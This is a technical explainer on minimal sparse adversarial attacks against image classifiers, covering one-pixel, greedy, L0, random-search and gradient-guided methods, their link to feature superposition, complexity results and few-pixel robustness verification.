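# What Minimal Sparse Adversarial Perturbations Reveal About a Network's Internal Representations

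## What is a minimal sparse perturbation, and what are shared representations?

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Small, well-chosen changes to the picture can make it give the wrong class. In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) recoloured one of the 1,024 pixels in a 32-by-32 picture of a dog, and the network labelled the result an airplane. With different one-pixel changes to the same picture, they got the network to assign it to each of the nine other classes, including automobile, bird and cat, each time with close to 100% confidence.

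Few pictures can be moved into any other class like this, as Su and colleagues note. On the original CIFAR-10 test set, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, changing one pixel changed the network's decision for 22.6% to 35.2% of the pictures they tried, depending on the network. The 68% in the paper's abstract comes from an altered version of the collection, with blurred and rotated pictures, and includes some that the networks already got wrong. Attacks have improved a lot since. In *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), a standard network classifies only about 6% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly after an attack that changes up to five pixels. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, changing up to 50 of 50,176 pixels reduces this to about 3%.

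Changing a handful of pixels is often enough to change a network's output. Determining whether those pixels also reveal something about how the network stores concepts is a separate and harder problem.

### Decisions, margins and attacks

A classifier computes one score per class, called a logit, and its decision is the class with the highest logit. The margin is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any other class:

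m(x) = z_y(x) − max over k ≠ y of z_k(x)

Here x is the picture, y its correct class and z_k(x) the logit of class k. Suppose a dog picture gets a logit of 9 for "dog", 6 for "cat" and less than 6 for every other class. The margin is then 3. To change the decision, an attacker has to lower the "dog" logit, raise the logit of "cat" or another class, or do both, until the margin falls below zero.

The perturbation, written δ, is the change the attacker adds to the picture. The altered picture x + δ is an adversarial example if the network's decision changes but a person would still give the picture its old label. An untargeted attack succeeds if the network chooses any wrong class, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one, such as "ship". In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the network and can compute the gradient, which gives the rate at which the margin changes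 as each input changes. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the network's outputs. Su and colleagues had only the class probabilities, and searched by comparing hundreds of candidate pixels and colours and combining them to make new candidates.

### Counting changes instead of measuring them

Write the picture as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour value. A minimal sparse perturbation is a solution of this problem:

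minimise ‖δ‖₀ subject to m(x + δ) < 0 and 0 ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1 for every i

The L0 count ‖δ‖₀ is the number of nonzero entries in δ, and the support of δ is the set of inputs it changes. The first condition requires the network's decision to change. The second keeps x + δ a valid image, with every pixel value between black and white. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, state the problem in essentially this form. Many people call the count the "L0 norm", but Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples*, point out that it isn't a true norm, because doubling every change doesn't change the count.

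That oddity matters because nothing in the problem limits how far a changed pixel may move. Most research on adversarial examples uses dense attacks, which may alter every input value but limit the size of the change, either by its largest single entry (L∞) or by its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries (L2). A 32 by 32 colour picture, for example, has 3,072 colour values. Shifting every value by 0.01 gives an L∞ size of 0.01, an L2 size of about 0.55 and an L0 count of 3,072, and hardly anyone would notice. Turning one black pixel white gives an L∞ size of 1, an L2 size of about 1.73 and an L0 count of 3. The white pixel is the bigger change by both dense measures, and people can see it. Croce and Hein (2019) note in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* that the pixels changed in a sparse attack usually have a completely different colour from their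 neighbours.

Dense and sparse attacks also differ in how well the gradient predicts their effects. The gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, but a sparse attack may switch a pixel from black to white. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* proves that the gradient's estimate for a single-pixel change can miss the true change in margin by up to λC/2, where C is the number of colour channels and λ measures how quickly the gradient varies as that pixel changes. The estimate can be useless in practice. Partway through an attack on a standard CIFAR-10 network, the correlation between the estimated and actual effects was −0.09. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) also reports that networks vulnerable to the usual attacks may withstand one-pixel attacks, and vice versa. A finding about dense attacks therefore needs a new test before anyone applies it to sparse ones.

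The meaning of an L0 count depends on the unit being counted. Croce and Hein count pixels, and a pixel counts once whether one or all three of its colour channels change. Cinà and colleagues count single colour values, so a count of five can cover anywhere from two to five pixels. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues, 2025) can also penalise whole groups of neighbouring pixels, on the grounds that people find grouped changes easier to interpret.

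"Minimal" describes what an attack aims for, because finding the smallest support exactly is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. A 32 by 32 picture has about nine trillion different sets of five pixels, even before considering their colours. Attacks therefore approximate, and the count they return is only an upper bound on the true minimum. Some attacks give much looser bounds than others. On one ImageNet network, Cinà and colleagues' method changed a median of 5 colour values, while four other attacks in the same comparison needed medians of 7, 12, 14 and 460. Other attacks don't minimise at all and accept any success within a fixed limit on the number of pixels, so some of the pixels they change may be unnecessary.

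### Features that share space

The other half of the subject concerns what happens inside the network. Each layer turns the picture into a list of numbers, its activations, and one can treat that list as a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, describe a feature as a property of the input, such as a curve or a dog's snout, that the layer represents as a direction in this space. The term is slippery. They considered three working definitions and declined to tie themselves firmly to any of them. What matters for the mathematics is the idea of directions. If feature i has direction vᵢ and the picture activates it by an amount aᵢ, then the layer's activations h are roughly the sum

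h ≈ a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_M v_M

where M is the number of features.

A space with d dimensions can hold at most d directions at right angles to one another. When a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, some of their directions must overlap, which is called superposition. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) give the example of ResNet-18, a common image network that computes 1,000 class logits from a layer of only 512 numbers.

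The cost of overlap shows up when a later part of the network reads a feature back. To read feature j, project the activations onto its direction. If all the directions have length one, the result is

vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ_{i≠j} aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ)

The first term is the feature's own activation. The sum is interference from every other active feature, each contributing in proportion to how much its direction overlaps with vⱼ. For example, if five features have directions evenly spaced around a circle in a two-dimensional layer, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and overlap by about 0.31. If a feature is absent but both its neighbours are active at strength 1, its reading is 0.62 instead of zero.

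Networks can tolerate this overlap because most features are inactive on any one picture, so the sum usually has few terms, and because a nonlinear step can filter out small amounts of interference. But Stevinson and colleagues write that an adversary can craft inputs that activate features in combinations that never occur in natural data. This report explains later how the geometry of the overlaps might turn changes to a few pixels into a large error.

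Researchers often find single neurons (single entries in a layer's list of activations) that respond to several unrelated features, but this doesn't prove superposition, because the features' directions may not overlap. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give a counterexample in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. If two features are stored at right angles and both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each of the two neurons responds to both features, yet the directions are still at right angles and each feature can be read without interference from the other. They also require that some decoder can recover the features to a stated accuracy, because features whose directions overlap too much to be told apart aren't stored in any useful sense. In what follows, features share a representation when their directions overlap, regardless of how individual neurons respond.

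### Three tools used alongside sparse attacks

An attribution method scores how much each input contributes to a decision. The simplest is the gradient saliency map, which colours each pixel by the size of the gradient there. Making the map doesn't require changing any pixels, so attribution is a natural comparison for an attack.

Adversarial training means training a network on attacked inputs to make it robust, or harder to fool. It also makes saliency maps sparser and more closely aligned with what people see in the picture. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) derives this effect for two-layer networks in the limit of very large width and very small perturbations.

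A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few active features from a large dictionary. Researchers have used SAEs to estimate unknown feature directions in both vision and language models, but these estimates may be unreliable. Shi and colleagues report that an SAE can split one of the network's features into several, and that SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests.

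### From changed pixels to shared features

Many researchers treat sparse perturbations as a kind of explanation. Cinà and colleagues suggest that L0 attacks can identify the characteristics that most influence a model's decisions. In *Optimized Instance Alteration for Explaining and Assessing Robustness of Classifiers*, Kuriabov, Miller and Li (2026) look for a sparse change that makes a classifier assign a chosen label to an image or table row, and use it to diagnose why the classifier went wrong. However, *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) calls adversarial perturbations typically uninterpretable, meaning that nobody can tell why they work.

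Getting from a set of changed pixels to a claim about overlapping features takes three steps:

1. The attack selected these inputs.
2. These inputs matter to the decision.
3. They matter because features share a representation.

Each step can fail separately, even the selection, which looks safest because anyone can read the support off the perturbation. The L0 problem may have many solutions of the same size, and attacks only approximate them. If a second attack, or the same attack from another random start, returns different pixels, then the support depends partly on how the search ran.

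Calling a pixel important can mean that changing it changes the network's decision, or, in a stronger sense, that the network relied on its original colour to make that decision. A successful attack shows only that changing these pixels to the chosen colours changes the decision. A patch of plain background might contribute nothing to the classification "dog", yet painting one of its pixels bright green could change the decision to "frog". Explaining why the network originally chose "dog" requires evidence of importance in the stronger sense, which the attack alone does not provide.

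The claim that representations are shared is the most ambitious. Gorton and Lewis (2025) state in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that one can attack a feature by perturbing the features in superposition with it. If that is right, the pixels in a support might be the ones that feed those overlapping features. But there are other explanations that don't involve features. Shamir and colleagues argue from geometry alone that changing about m inputs should usually be enough to move a network with m classes from any class to any other. They tested this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, and found examples in which changing the values of the same 11 pixels could make the network classify a digit as any other digit with high confidence. Their argument allows pixel values outside the valid range, so it doesn't apply directly to real images.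 Still, if the same 11 pixels work for every target, we can hardly learn much from their location about which features any particular pair of classes shares.

Conversely, a network might be full of superposition even if the support of a given attack provides no evidence of it. Shi and colleagues rank claims about features on a six-level scale, from "some decoder can detect this feature in the activations" to an account that correctly predicts how the network will behave in cases it was not fitted to. "They matter because" is a causal claim near the top of that scale, so the evidence for it must include an intervention on the features themselves, which a list of pixels does not provide. The evidence tying attacks to overlapping features comes mostly from dense attacks, including those of Stevinson and colleagues, who limited the L2 and L∞ size of their perturbations but not the number of pixels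 changed.

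## How are small sets of decisive pixels found?

To change a network's decision with as few pixels as possible, an attacker has to choose the pixels and their new colours together, because turning a pixel white may change the decision even if turning it green has no effect. A 224 by 224 ImageNet image has about 10¹⁷⁰ sets of 50 pixels, far too many to try.

Dense attacks follow the gradient, but the L0 count has no useful gradient. It jumps from 0 to 1 the moment a pixel changes at all, and stays at 1 however far the pixel then moves. The margin does have a gradient, but it can mislead when a pixel changes colour outright. Suppose that brightening a black pixel by t gives the margin

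m(t) = 1 − 4t + 5t²

At t = 0 the slope is −4, so the gradient predicts that turning the pixel white (t = 1) will lower the margin from 1 to −3 and change the decision. The true margin at t = 1 is 2, and the margin never drops below 0.2 at any brightness, so this pixel can't change the decision on its own. The predicted and true margins at t = 1 differ by 5, the largest error that the bound λC/2 from *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* allows for λ = 10 and a single colour channel (C = 1).

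### Adding pixels step by step

The simplest approach is greedy: change whichever pixel looks best now, then look again. JSMA, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, is an early example from Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*. It is a white-box attack with a target class t. For each input i, it works out how quickly the network's output for the target, F_t, rises as the input gets brighter, and how quickly the outputs for all other classes rise in total. The score is

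S_i = (∂F_t/∂x_i) × |Σ_{j≠t} ∂F_j/∂x_i|

provided that the target's output rises and the others' total falls. Otherwise the score is zero.

Very few pixels both raise the target class's output and lower the others, so Papernot and colleagues score pixels in pairs. In their example, one pixel raises the target's output at a rate of 5 but also raises the others at 0.1, while a second lowers the others at 6 but also lowers the target at 0.5. Neither qualifies alone, but together they raise the target at 4.5 and lower the others at 5.9. The attack turns both pixels fully on, recomputes the gradients and repeats until the network classifies the image as the target or the attack reaches a limit on changed pixels. On MNIST digits, it reached the target class 97.1% of the time and changed about 32 of the 784 pixels on average.

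The computation needed to score pairs grows quickly with image size. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) gives a figure of about 2³⁶ operations per step for a 299 by 299 colour picture, and counts JSMA as failing on ImageNet for this reason. JSMA also never removes a pixel it has chosen, so the first pair stays in the support even if it becomes unnecessary once the tenth is added.

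*GreedyFool* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2020) fixes this with a second phase. In the first phase, the attack adds the unused pixel with the largest gradient, adjusts the colours of all the pixels chosen so far, and repeats until the decision changes. In the second, it takes the pixel whose colour changed least, restores its original colour, and tries the remaining changes at a range of strengths. If any strength still fools the network, the pixel keeps its original colour. If none does, the attack marks the pixel as necessary and moves on to the next. On CIFAR-10, the attack changed a median of 4 pixels, compared with 13 for JSMA.

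GreedyFool multiplies each pixel's gradient by a weight that depends on how noticeable a change there would be, as estimated by a separate network. By default, the 30% of pixels where changes would be most noticeable get a weight of zero. The attack skips these pixels no matter how much they affect the classifier, so their absence from a support is not evidence that the classifier ignores them.

### Thinning out a dense attack

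Carlini and Wagner work in the opposite direction. Their L0 attack begins with every pixel allowed to change and takes pixels away. Each round has three steps:

1. Run an L2 attack that may alter only the allowed pixels. It minimises ‖δ‖₂² + c·f(x + δ), where f stays positive until the network chooses the target class and c sets how much success counts against size.
2. Multiply each pixel's change by the gradient of f at the altered picture. This estimates how much the pixel contributed to the attack's success.
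3. Forbid the pixel that contributed least, and start the next round from the current solution.

The rounds continue until the L2 attack fails. Forbidding the pixel with the smallest change would be simpler, but it changes about 1.5 times as many pixels. On MNIST, the iterative attack needed to change 16 pixels on average to turn a digit into a chosen other digit, while two versions of JSMA needed 45 and 56.

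On ImageNet, the attack changed an average of 48 pixels when any wrong class would do, 410 for an average target class and 5,200 for the hardest targets. The size of a decisive set therefore depends heavily on which wrong classes the attacker will accept.

Carlini and Wagner describe the set their attack finds as "minimal (but possibly not minimum)". Suppose that changing pixel A alone changes the decision, and so does changing B and C together. An attack that starts with all three and discards A first will end with B and C. It can't drop either, so the set is minimal, but it is twice the size of the minimum. GreedyFool's second phase has the same weakness.

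*SparseFool* (Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2018) replaces the L0 count with the L1 size of the perturbation, the sum of the absolute changes, which is easier to minimise and tends to concentrate the change in a few inputs. It also treats the decision boundary, the surface where the margin is zero, as flat near the picture. The attack first runs DeepFool, a fast L2 attack, to find a nearby point on the boundary, and computes the direction w perpendicular to the boundary there. It then moves the single input with the largest entry in w far enough to reach the flat boundary.

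The input with the largest weight often reaches black or white before the picture reaches the boundary. Suppose w = (5, 3, 1) and the changes to the inputs, weighted by w, must add up to 4 to reach the boundary. The first input can rise by only 0.6, which contributes 5 × 0.6 = 3. The attack holds it there and raises the second input by a third, which contributes the remaining 1. The third input never changes. Because real boundaries curve, the attack then checks the network's decision. If the decision hasn't changed, the attack makes a new flat approximation of the boundary and repeats the process.

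A search for decisive pixels has to keep pixel values within the valid range throughout, because clipping them at the end can undo the attack. Modas and colleagues first tried a version of DeepFool that minimises L1 size without this limit. It fooled one ImageNet network on nearly every picture by changing an average of 0.037% of the pixels, but the success rate fell to 13% when they clipped the values to the valid range. SparseFool, which respects the limit throughout, fooled four ImageNet networks on every picture by changing a median of 0.14% to 0.29% of the pixels. As a control, they also gave random pixels extreme values, matching the number of changed values in each colour channel. This fooled the networks on only 10% to 18% of pictures, so the choice of pixels and colours clearly mattered. A later method, GreedyFool, needed a median of 27 pixels on ImageNet, compared with about 80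 for SparseFool.

Minimising L1 size isn't the same as minimising the count, because L1 also penalises moving a pixel a long way. The σ-zero attack of Cinà and colleagues stays closer to the count by replacing it with a smooth approximation:

‖δ‖₀ ≈ Σᵢ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ), with σ = 0.001

Changing one colour value by 0.5 adds 0.996 to this sum, close to the 1 it would add to the true count. A change of 0.01 adds 0.09, and an unchanged value adds nothing. Unlike the true count, the approximation has a gradient, so the attack can reduce it together with the margin.

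On its own, the approximation leads to tiny changes almost everywhere, which add little to the approximation but still count as changes. σ-zero therefore resets any change below a threshold to zero after every step. The threshold starts at 0.3, rises when the current image fools the network so that more changes are removed, and falls when it doesn't so that fewer are. After 1,000 steps, the attack returns the sparsest successful perturbation it found. The attack that comes closest to it in sparsity, a version of one by Brendel and colleagues, has to start from an image that the network already misclassifies, and it takes around 100 times as long on some ImageNet networks.

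### Trial and error

The one-pixel attack of Su and colleagues uses no gradients. Each candidate is five numbers, two for the pixel's position and three for its colour. The attack starts with 400 random candidates, and in each generation it makes 400 new ones, each by combining the numbers of three existing candidates. It compares each new candidate only with its own parent and keeps the better one. This keeps the population varied, since one good candidate can't quickly replace the rest. The attack runs for at most 100 generations, or about 40,000 evaluations of the network.

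When Su and colleagues used evolutionary search to change a single pixel in large photographs, it changed the decision of AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, on only 16% of them. But the method can find very small sets. Modas and colleagues ran it with one pixel, then two, and so on until it succeeded. On CIFAR-10 pictures it needed about two pixels, while SparseFool needed 11 to 13, but it took more than 100 seconds per picture and SparseFool took less than one. On MNIST, however, the evolutionary search changed over five times as many pixels as SparseFool.

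Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *Sparse-RS*, simplified trial and error so much that it became practical for large pictures. The attack has a budget of k pixels:

1. Pick k pixels at random and push every colour channel of each one to 0 or 1, again at random.
2. Swap some of them for other random pixels with random extreme colours.
3. If the margin falls, keep the new set. Otherwise go back to the old one.
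4. Repeat with fewer swaps at a time as the search goes on.

This black-box attack outperformed white-box attacks, which have access to the network's gradient. With 50 pixels and 10,000 queries (evaluations of the network), it raised the error of one ImageNet network, VGG, to 98.2%. The best white-box attack that also measured its changes by number of pixels reached 87.0%. Croce and colleagues attribute the difference to the discrete structure of the problem, which suits random swaps better than continuous steps.

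When allowed to change 150 pixels, the attack fooled VGG on every picture, and for half of them it needed 25 queries or fewer. Twenty-five queries are too few to search 50,176 pixels carefully, so with a limit this high, a great many different sets must work, and the one the attack returns probably carries little information about the network.

### From three attacks to one

Sparse-PGD (Zhong, Huang and Liu, 2024) uses gradients to find an attack within a fixed pixel budget. It adapts projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard dense attack, which repeatedly takes a gradient step and then forces the perturbation back within the allowed size. Sparse-PGD gives every pixel a continuous score, and the k highest-scoring pixels form the support, the set of pixels the attack changes. It takes gradient steps on both the scores and the colours, and redraws the support when progress stalls. One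 version updates colours only for pixels currently in the support, while the other also updates them for pixels outside it. Neither version is stronger on every network.

Sparse-PGD and Sparse-RS fail on different pictures, so researchers have been measuring robustness with both. The ensemble, sparse-AutoAttack, runs the two versions of sparse-PGD and then Sparse-RS, and counts a picture as broken if any of them succeeds. This is thorough but slow, taking the equivalent of up to 70,000 network evaluations per picture if a backward pass, which computes the gradient, counts as two evaluations.

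*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* replaces the ensemble with a single attack, Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS). GRS is based on the observation that every attack of this kind repeatedly proposes a new set of pixels and colours, then decides whether to accept it. Sparse-PGD uses the gradient to choose its proposals and accepts them all, so a misleading gradient can make the result worse. Sparse-RS proposes at random and accepts only improvements, so its result never gets worse, but it wastes many queries when the gradient could have helped.

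A simple model shows how much the acceptance rule matters. Suppose that 50 of a picture's 1,024 pixels are helpful, each lowering the margin by the same amount, and that an attack with a budget of 20 pixels needs at least 10 helpful ones. If the attack has no information about which pixels help and accepts every proposal, each set it tries succeeds with a chance of at most about one in 70 million. Now let it swap one random pixel at a time and keep only the swaps that lower the margin. When the set already contains j helpful pixels, a swap has to remove one of the 20 − j unhelpful ones and bring in one of the 50 − j helpful ones still outside, so it succeeds with probability

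(20 − j)/20 × (50 − j)/1004

The chance of finding a helpful pixel at each step is about 1 in 20 at the start and 1 in 45 for the tenth helpful pixel. The average waits add up to around 300 steps. The model assumes that the effects of separate pixels add up, which seems reasonable for small moves. On real networks, the effect of adding one pixel and dropping another at the same time had a correlation of at least 0.95 with the sum of the two separate effects.

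GRS keeps this acceptance rule and uses the gradient only to make better proposals. It follows five rules:

1. **Accept a swap only if it lowers the true margin.** The gradient's own estimate of the improvement never decides.
2. **Follow the gradient loosely when choosing pixels to add.** GRS draws a pixel with probability proportional to exp(z/T), where z is the number of standard deviations by which its gradient score exceeds the average and T = 4. A pixel four standard deviations above average is then only 2.7 times as likely as an average one.
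3. **Follow it more closely when choosing pixels to drop.** Here T = 1, which would make the same pixel 55 times as likely. The gradient is often a better guide to what a pixel already in the set contributes than to what a new one would.
4. **Set a new pixel's colour from the sign of the gradient.** Each channel goes to 0 or 1, whichever the gradient favours, and the search spends no further steps on adjusting it.
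5. **Don't propose the same pixel twice until a swap succeeds.** The gradient stays the same in the meantime, so the search would otherwise keep returning to a few high-scoring pixels.

The comparison with the ensemble covers 18 settings, 13 on CIFAR-10 and 5 on ImageNet. In 17 of them, GRS was at least as strong as the ensemble's best single member, and either stronger than the whole ensemble or within one percentage point of it. GRS was significantly stronger than the ensemble in 8 settings, significantly weaker in 1 and level in the other 9. It needs less than half the ensemble's computation and ran 3.7 to 5.0 times as fast on CIFAR-10. For six of the settings, the table shows the percentage of pictures that the network still classified correctly after the attack, so lower figures mean a stronger attack.

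| Network and pixel budget | Better sparse-PGD version | Sparse-RS | Ensemble | GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard, 5 pixels | 8.7 | 6.8 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-10, robust to L∞ attacks (Cui), 20 pixels | 9.1 | 6.5 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| CIFAR-10, robust to L2 attacks (Sehwag), 20 pixels | 5.8 | 10.9 | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against sparse attacks (sTRADES), 20 pixels | 80.5 | 61.4 | 61.3 | 58.0 |
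| ImageNet, standard, 50 pixels | 3.7 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| ImageNet, robust to L∞ attacks (XCiT), 50 pixels | 30.5 | 40.3 | 28.4 | 26.4 |

Sparse-PGD performs very poorly against the sTRADES network, which was trained on sparse-PGD attacks, but random search still finds successful attacks. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence that no small decisive set exists. GRS also misses some sets. On the XCiT network, running GRS and the ensemble together leaves 23.4% of images correctly classified, three percentage points fewer than GRS alone.

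When GRS accepts every proposed swap instead of checking each one, it fails on 9 to 29 percentage points more pictures. In an earlier version of the attack, giving new pixels random colours lowered the success rate on CIFAR-10 by 0.9 to 2.5 points, and choosing the pixels at random lowered it by only 0.5 to 1.3. So on these small pictures, the gradient helps less with choosing pixels than with choosing colours, and both uses help far less than checking each swap. The final set of changed pixels therefore depends a good deal on which swaps happened to be proposed first.

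GRS can't replace a black-box attack where gradients are unavailable. Three of its settings came from tests on just two ImageNet networks, although the gains were similar on other images and mostly carried over to other networks.

### The smallest set or a fixed budget?

GRS is the strongest single attack in that comparison, but it doesn't look for a minimal set. Given a budget of 50 pixels, it starts by changing 50 and stops as soon as the network misclassifies the image, even if 40 of the changes do nothing. Sparse-RS and sparse-PGD do the same. This is fine for measuring whether an attacker with 50 pixels can succeed, but it's a serious problem for anyone who wants to treat each changed pixel as evidence about the network.

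| Attack | What it aims for | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| JSMA | First success within a limit, with no pixels removed afterwards | Colour values |
| GreedyFool | As few changes as possible | Pixels |
| Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack | As few changes as possible | Pixels |
| SparseFool | Smallest L1 size, as a stand-in for few changes | Colour values, reported as a share of pixels |
| σ-zero | As few changes as possible | Colour values |
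| One-pixel attack | Success within a fixed budget | Pixels |
| Sparse-RS | Success within a fixed budget | Either |
| Sparse-PGD and GRS | Success within a fixed budget | Pixels in the comparison above |

The ranking of attacks can reverse depending on their goal and on whether changes are counted in pixels or colour values. Cinà and colleagues counted colour values, gave σ-zero 1,000 steps, and found it stronger than Sparse-RS and both versions of sparse-PGD in 17 of 18 comparisons. The GRS comparison counts pixels and allows 10,000 steps. With five pixels changed, the standard CIFAR-10 network still classifies 26.7% of pictures correctly under σ-zero, against 6.8% under Sparse-RS. Part of the reason is that σ-zero does not favour changing all three channels of one pixel over changing one channel in each of three pixels, which uses three times as much of a pixel budget.

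Running a fixed-budget attack with increasing budgets can still bound the size of the smallest set, as Modas and colleagues did with the one-pixel attack. On the standard CIFAR-10 network, the earlier version of GRS left 21.8% of pictures correctly classified when it changed three pixels, about 6% with five and 0.1% with ten. So for most pictures on this network, the smallest decisive set has at most three pixels. One can also start from any successful perturbation and restore its pixels one by one, as GreedyFool does in its second phase. This removes pixels the attack didn't need, but the result is still minimal only in Carlini and Wagner's sense.

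### Changing whole blocks

Some attacks look for a few compact patches instead of scattered pixels. StrAttack, which Xu, Liu and colleagues introduced in *Structured Adversarial Attack* (2018), divides the picture into blocks G₁, G₂, … and minimises

f(x + δ) + γ‖δ‖₂² + τ Σ_g ‖δ_{G_g}‖₂

The first term is a loss that falls as the network's output moves towards the target class, the second keeps the whole perturbation small, and the third adds up the L2 sizes of the blocks. The constants γ and τ set the balance between the three terms. Two constraints keep colours within the valid range and limit the largest single change.

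The third term produces patches because it adds up the block sizes without squaring them. Changing one value by 1 in an untouched block adds 1 to the sum. Changing a second value by 1 in the same block raises that block's size from 1 to √2, which adds only 0.41. Four such changes add 2 if they share a block, but 4 if they're spread over four blocks. With a squared penalty, they would add 4 wherever they were, so the term wouldn't favour patches. The unsquared term also drives blocks that contribute little to exactly zero. The blocks may overlap, which makes the result depend less on where the grid is placed.

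Two later attacks change how the patches form. GSE, from Sadiku, Wagner and colleagues (2023), uses no fixed grid. Its first phase penalises changes to each pixel separately and lowers the penalty for pixels near those already altered, so the changes gather into regions. Its second phase reduces the L2 size of the change within those regions only. ATOS, from Heshmati and colleagues, applies a smooth approximation of the L0 count to overlapping groups, much as σ-zero does to single colour values. It therefore tries to reduce the number of active groups, whereas StrAttack reduces the sum of their magnitudes. A group in ATOS can be a single colour value, a pixel or a patch of neighbouring pixels.

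A group-sparse perturbation often changes more pixels than necessary, because changing extra pixels within a block adds little to the penalty. The penalty also partly accounts for the perturbation's compact shape. If StrAttack changes a whole patch on a dog's ear, a single pixel there may be responsible for most of the effect. Restoring the pixels one at a time would help show whether the others mattered, as would rerunning the attack with a shifted grid or smaller blocks.

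## Do different attacks and networks agree on the pixels?

If we can learn something about a network from a handful of changed pixels, a second attack on the same picture should find roughly the same pixels. Whether we can expect that depends on what "minimal" means. A set of pixels is decisive if changing them can flip the network's decision. A decisive set is smallest if no decisive set has fewer pixels, and irreducible if no smaller set inside it is decisive. Every smallest set is irreducible, but an irreducible set can have more pixels than a smallest one.

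### One picture, thousands of irreducible sets

Suppose a picture has a margin of 4, so the decision changes only when the margin falls by more than 4, and suppose the effects of changing separate pixels add up. One strong pixel can lower the margin by 5, each of four medium pixels can lower it by 2.5, and each of twenty weak pixels can lower it by 1.

| Pixels changed | Fall in margin | Number of such sets |
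|---|---|---|
| The strong pixel | 5 | 1 |
| Two medium pixels | 5 | 6 |
| One medium and two weak pixels | 4.5 | 760 |
| Five weak pixels | 5 | 15,504 |

Removing any pixel from any of these sets reduces the fall to 4 or less, so all 16,271 sets are irreducible, but only one is the smallest. Two attacks could return irreducible sets with no pixel in common. Without the strong pixel, six sets would tie for smallest, and a perfect attack would have to pick one arbitrarily.

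In real networks, the effects of changing pixels aren't always additive, so an attack may not reach an irreducible set. Suppose changing pixel A lowers the margin from 4 to −1, and changing B or C alone raises it by 3, but changing both B and C has no effect. Changing all three flips the decision, and restoring any one of them undoes the flip. An attack that restores one pixel at a time would stop with all three changed, although changing A alone is enough.

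### How hard is the smallest set to find?

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) study this as the "minimum change required" query in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*. The problem is to decide whether flipping at most a given number k of a binary input's entries can change a two-class classifier's decision.

The query is easy to answer for decision trees and single-layer networks. A single-layer network's decision depends on a weighted sum, so one can rank the entries by how far each flip moves the sum towards the other class, flip the top k and check whether the class changes. For multilayer networks with the common ReLU activation, the query is NP-complete, even with only a few layers.

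Barceló and colleagues prove this using the vertex cover problem, which asks for the fewest nodes in a graph that touch every link. A network could have one input per node, all initially switched off, and change its decision only when every link has at least one end switched on. Finding its smallest decisive set would then mean solving the vertex cover problem. If the graph is a ring of four nodes, each pair of opposite nodes touches every link, and no single node does. The network therefore has two smallest decisive sets with no inputs in common.

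The query appears to get harder with depth. For networks whose weights have a limited number of digits, Barceló and colleagues show that it is strictly harder with 36 layers than with 6, under an unproved but plausible assumption about complexity classes. Pruning takes little computation. Starting from 50 changed pixels and restoring them one at a time, until no other pixel can be restored without undoing the attack, takes at most 50 + 49 + … + 1 = 1,275 evaluations of the network, if the colours of the remaining changed pixels stay fixed.

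Explaining why the network made its original decision is even harder. A sufficient reason is a set of inputs whose present values guarantee the decision, whatever values the other inputs take. For multilayer networks, finding the smallest sufficient reason belongs to a class of problems that researchers believe are harder than NP-complete ones. A decisive set must include at least one input from every sufficient reason, because the decision can't change while any sufficient reason is left intact. But one input from each is enough, so the changed pixels may be only a small part of what supported the original decision.

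### What can a verifier settle?

These are worst-case results, and small networks are often manageable. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that no allowed change will alter the network's decision. For changes to up to five pixels in a 28 by 28 image, it has to rule out about 2.4 trillion sets of pixels, each with every possible choice of colours. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024) covers these sets with larger, overlapping blocks of pixels, chosen so that every small set lies inside at least one block. Proving that a block is safe also proves that every small set inside it is safe.

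*FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) divides up the problem more flexibly. Its verifier replaces the margin with a linear function that never exceeds it. The five-pixel change that lowers a linear function most is easy to find, as it is for a single-layer network. If the function stays above zero under that change, the picture is safe. Otherwise the verifier splits the problem into cases, for example by fixing one pixel that must be among those changed, and computes a tighter bound for each. If a case is narrowed to five specific pixels and still isn't proved safe, an exact solver either rules out an attack on those pixels or finds one that succeeds.

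On small networks for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, this verifier proved 87.2% of the candidate cases safe against five-pixel changes for fully connected networks and 85.9% for convolutional ones. The best earlier verifier proved 42.5% and 61.4%. The average times were 75 and 151 seconds.

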